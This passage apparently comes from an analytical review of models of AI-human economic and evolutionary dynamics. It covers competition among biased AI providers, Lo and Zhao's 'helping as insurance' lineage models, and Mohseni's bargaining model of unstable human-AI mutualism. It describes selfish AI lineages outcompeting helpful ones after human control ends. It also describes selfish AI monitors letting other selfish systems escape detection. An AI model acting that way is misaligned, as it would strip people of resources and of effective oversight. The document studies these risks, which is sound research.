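Competition doesn't remove a bias that all the providers share. Suppose some patients need no drug, and both providers gain an extra 0.3 whenever the doctor prescribes one. Every mixture of their utilities includes this gain, so the smallest possible ε is 0.15. The theorem then guarantees only that the doctor does at most 0.3 worse than with a perfectly aligned provider.

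Providers are also likely to share an interest in keeping costs down. In the model, honest advice costs no more to give than biased advice. If careful answers used more computing power, every provider might prefer to give less careful ones, as the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' token market came to do. The theorem does not cover this case, because providers in the model care only about what the user does. They have no costs, market shares or profits to reinvest, so none can vanish.

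The user must also be able to compare providers before she chooses. In Ying and colleagues' contract experiments, the client never found out which bidders had lied, and the bidders kept lying. Finally, competition favors providers that give the user whatever she wants. If the doctor earned a commission on each prescription, competition could favor providers that increased her commissions over those that helped her patients.

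Collina and colleagues first tested whether mixtures match users better than single providers do. The language model GPT-4.1 mini stood in for the user, rating 1,000 moral scenarios after being instructed to act as an ordinary person. The same model, given 100 rewordings of that instruction, stood in for the providers. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. In a similar test that used average human ratings of films, the reduction was about 71%. A plain average did worse on the films than the best single provider, so the weights matter, but the theorem only requires that suitable weights exist, not that anyone knows them.

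Another test compared nine language models with individual people who had answered American opinion surveys. Weighted mixtures of the models again matched people's answers better than any single model did. But these tests measured average error, and the theorem requires a close match for every outcome, so they don't show how large ε would be in practice.

The last test simulated competition among up to six providers, using small tables of actions and outcomes. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees, and in most cases adding a second provider greatly improved the user's result. The program calculated each provider's best answer, so the simulation checks the mathematics rather than how companies behave.

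### Helping as insurance

Hendrycks concedes that altruism can evolve when others return the favour, and Lo and Zhao describe how people might do so for AI systems. Copies of the same model share software and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable all of them, much as one bad period wiped out all of Kuhle's rational entrepreneurs. If people then repair mainly the copies that had helped them, helping people insures a copy against such faults.

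In their model, a failure strikes each AI generation with probability p. In a normal generation, a copy that helps people has a fraction c fewer successors than a selfish one. After a failure, people restore a fraction s of the helpful copies and 1 − s of the selfish ones. The lineage can also restore some copies itself, and h is its capacity to do so relative to people's. If a fraction f of the copies help, the lineage's long-run growth rate is, apart from a constant,

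p × log(1 − s + h + f(2s − 1)) + (1 − p) × log(1 − fc).

Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations, helping costs 10%, people always restore the right copies, and the lineage cannot restore any copies itself. The table shows the results over 100 generations with two failures.

| Copies that help | Size after 98 normal generations, relative to a selfish lineage | Fraction left by the two failures | Combined effect |
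|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 37.3% | 1% | 0.37% |
| 20% | 13.8% | 4% | 0.55% |
| 50% | 0.66% | 25% | 0.16% |
| 100% | 0.003% | 100% | 0.003% |

The lineage in which 20% of copies help grows fastest in the long run. Like Kelly's gambler, it gives up some growth in good times so that a bad outcome does not ruin it. The best fraction here is p/c, and less accurate support or a greater capacity for self-repair can only lower it. Because helping takes a share c of output, a lineage that helps a fraction p/c of the time spends a share p of its output on people. When failures are rare, this kind of insurance therefore supports very little help, at most 2% of output for a failure rate of 2%.

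### How accurate people must be, and how dependent the systems

Selection favours any amount of help only if people choose accurately enough which copies to restore and the lineage cannot recover too well by itself. The table applies Lo and Zhao's formulas to the same example.

| Accuracy of people's support (s) | Copies that help, if the lineage cannot restore itself | Self-repair, relative to human repair, at which helping ends |
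|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 15% | 13% |
| 90% | 8% | 6% |
| 85% | 0% | none needed |

If people are right less than about 86% of the time, too many selfish copies get the same help without giving anything in return. Even if people are always right, helping ends once the lineage can restore a fifth as many copies as people can.

The model assumes that the copies in a lineage act independently. If they all behave alike, each lineage is wholly helpful or wholly selfish, and the requirement is much stricter. In the example, helpful lineages would then outgrow selfish ones only if people restored helpful copies about 175 times as often as selfish copies, which means an accuracy of about 99.4%.

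People could also give helpful systems more data, hardware or money in normal times. Selection then favours lineages in which every copy helps, provided that the extra reward makes up for the output lost by helping. If people are 90% accurate in identifying helpful copies and helping uses 10% of a copy's output, the reward has to be worth 12.5% of output, because some of it goes to selfish copies. But if the reward makes up for the lost output, the help becomes a paid service.

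### Why making people better off is not enough

Healthier and richer people can build more data centres and repair more systems, but this gives a helpful AI lineage no advantage if people do it for every lineage alike. A selfish lineage then gains just as much without spending resources on helping. The helpful lineage falls behind however much better off people become, as in Lo and Zhao's example, where people reward everyone equally for a service.

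Deciding which systems to repair raises the same problem among people, because someone has to find out which ones were helpful and everyone shares the benefit. If people who check always judge correctly and the rest choose at random, about 71% of people must check to reach the accuracy needed in the example. Lo and Zhao find that people who check die out if everyone benefits equally. Their model assumes that people inherit the habit of checking, which is a strong assumption, since a government agency could check and pay for it through taxes.

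AI systems may also come to need people less. In the example, with perfect accuracy, a lineage that spends 1% of its output on helping people has 10% of its copies restored. If spending the same 1% on its own back-ups would restore 11%, selection favours lineages that put all their recovery spending into back-ups and stop helping. The switch is sudden because the two ways of recovering copies are perfect substitutes.

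Growth in the number of AI systems can also end helping if people's capacity for repair is fixed. Suppose a lineage's self-repair starts at 2% of what people can do for each copy. When there are about ten times as many copies, people can do only a tenth as much for each, so self-repair reaches 20% of what they can do, the level at which helping ends. If AI systems cannot multiply without human repair, failures may reduce their numbers enough to make helping advantageous again.

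These changes could take a long time. Lo and Zhao simulated what happens after people stop controlling which systems multiply but continue to favour helpful ones in repairs. With 50 AI generations to each human generation, on average at least 87% of copies still helped during the first human generation, but the long-run levels were between 20% and 48%. Getting close to those levels typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years if each lasts six months. Most systems could therefore still be helpful decades after controls ended, even as the share that help was falling towards a much lower level.

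The help that survives may also be too little to sustain the human population. In another set of simulations, Lo and Zhao assumed that the population would eventually shrink unless at least 32% of AI activity helped people. That share started below 32% but could rise as the human population grew and could repair more systems. It passed 32% within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs, which differed only in when failures occurred. Early failures tended to favour people because they slowed the growth of the AI population. Lo and Zhao regard such thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, since the quantities behind them are hard to estimate.

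### When AI systems no longer need people

People who supply something that AI systems need can bargain for a share of the output. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this as a bargain over a fixed stock of resources. The relationship is a mutualism, the biological term for one that benefits both partners, only if people end up better off than they were before AI.

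Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in people's hands. By Mohseni's formula, people then need 20% of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI that doesn't care about people will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them. A bargain that benefits both sides is therefore possible if the AI would lose 30%, but not if it would lose only 10%, however productive it becomes.

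Even when such a bargain is possible, people may not get it. An AI with all the bargaining power gives people only enough to keep them working, or to match what they would have if talks failed. Competition among AI systems for human help raises people's share, but never above the value of that help. If several identical groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. Mohseni concludes that people keep leverage only if they control something the AI cannot get elsewhere.

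The economist Anton Korinek argued in 2019 that an economy need not depend on human demand, though people might still matter as customers after their work has lost its value. The earlier example of 3,000 self-copying machines shows how an economy can run without human customers, since all the machines' output goes into replacing machines.

People's influence would weaken long before that point, as their share of purchases fell. Suppose a firm spends 2% of its revenue on treating people well, and human customers will pay 5% more because of it. The practice pays for itself only if people account for at least 40% of the firm's sales. If AI-run firms that do not value the practice become the main buyers, their purchases, rather than people's, will determine which agents stay in business.

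AI systems that care about people also have a reason to leave the giving to others. If ten systems all want people to have enough to live on, a gift from one serves the goal of all ten, but only the giver has less left to grow with. Mohseni shows that if systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and any system with resources cares too little about people, people's share falls until they are no better off than before AI, or worse off.

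Penalties, including the loss of customers, can stop selfish AI systems from outcompeting caring ones. Suppose caring systems leave 20% of their resources to people and selfish ones leave nothing. Selfish systems can't spread if the chance of catching them, multiplied by the fraction of resources they then lose, is more than 20%. If people catch half of them, each one caught must lose more than 40%. If AI systems do the monitoring, selfish monitors let other selfish systems go, so the chance of detection falls as selfishness spreads. If that chance is 50% when selfish systems are rare and the penalty is 80%, selfish systems die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more.
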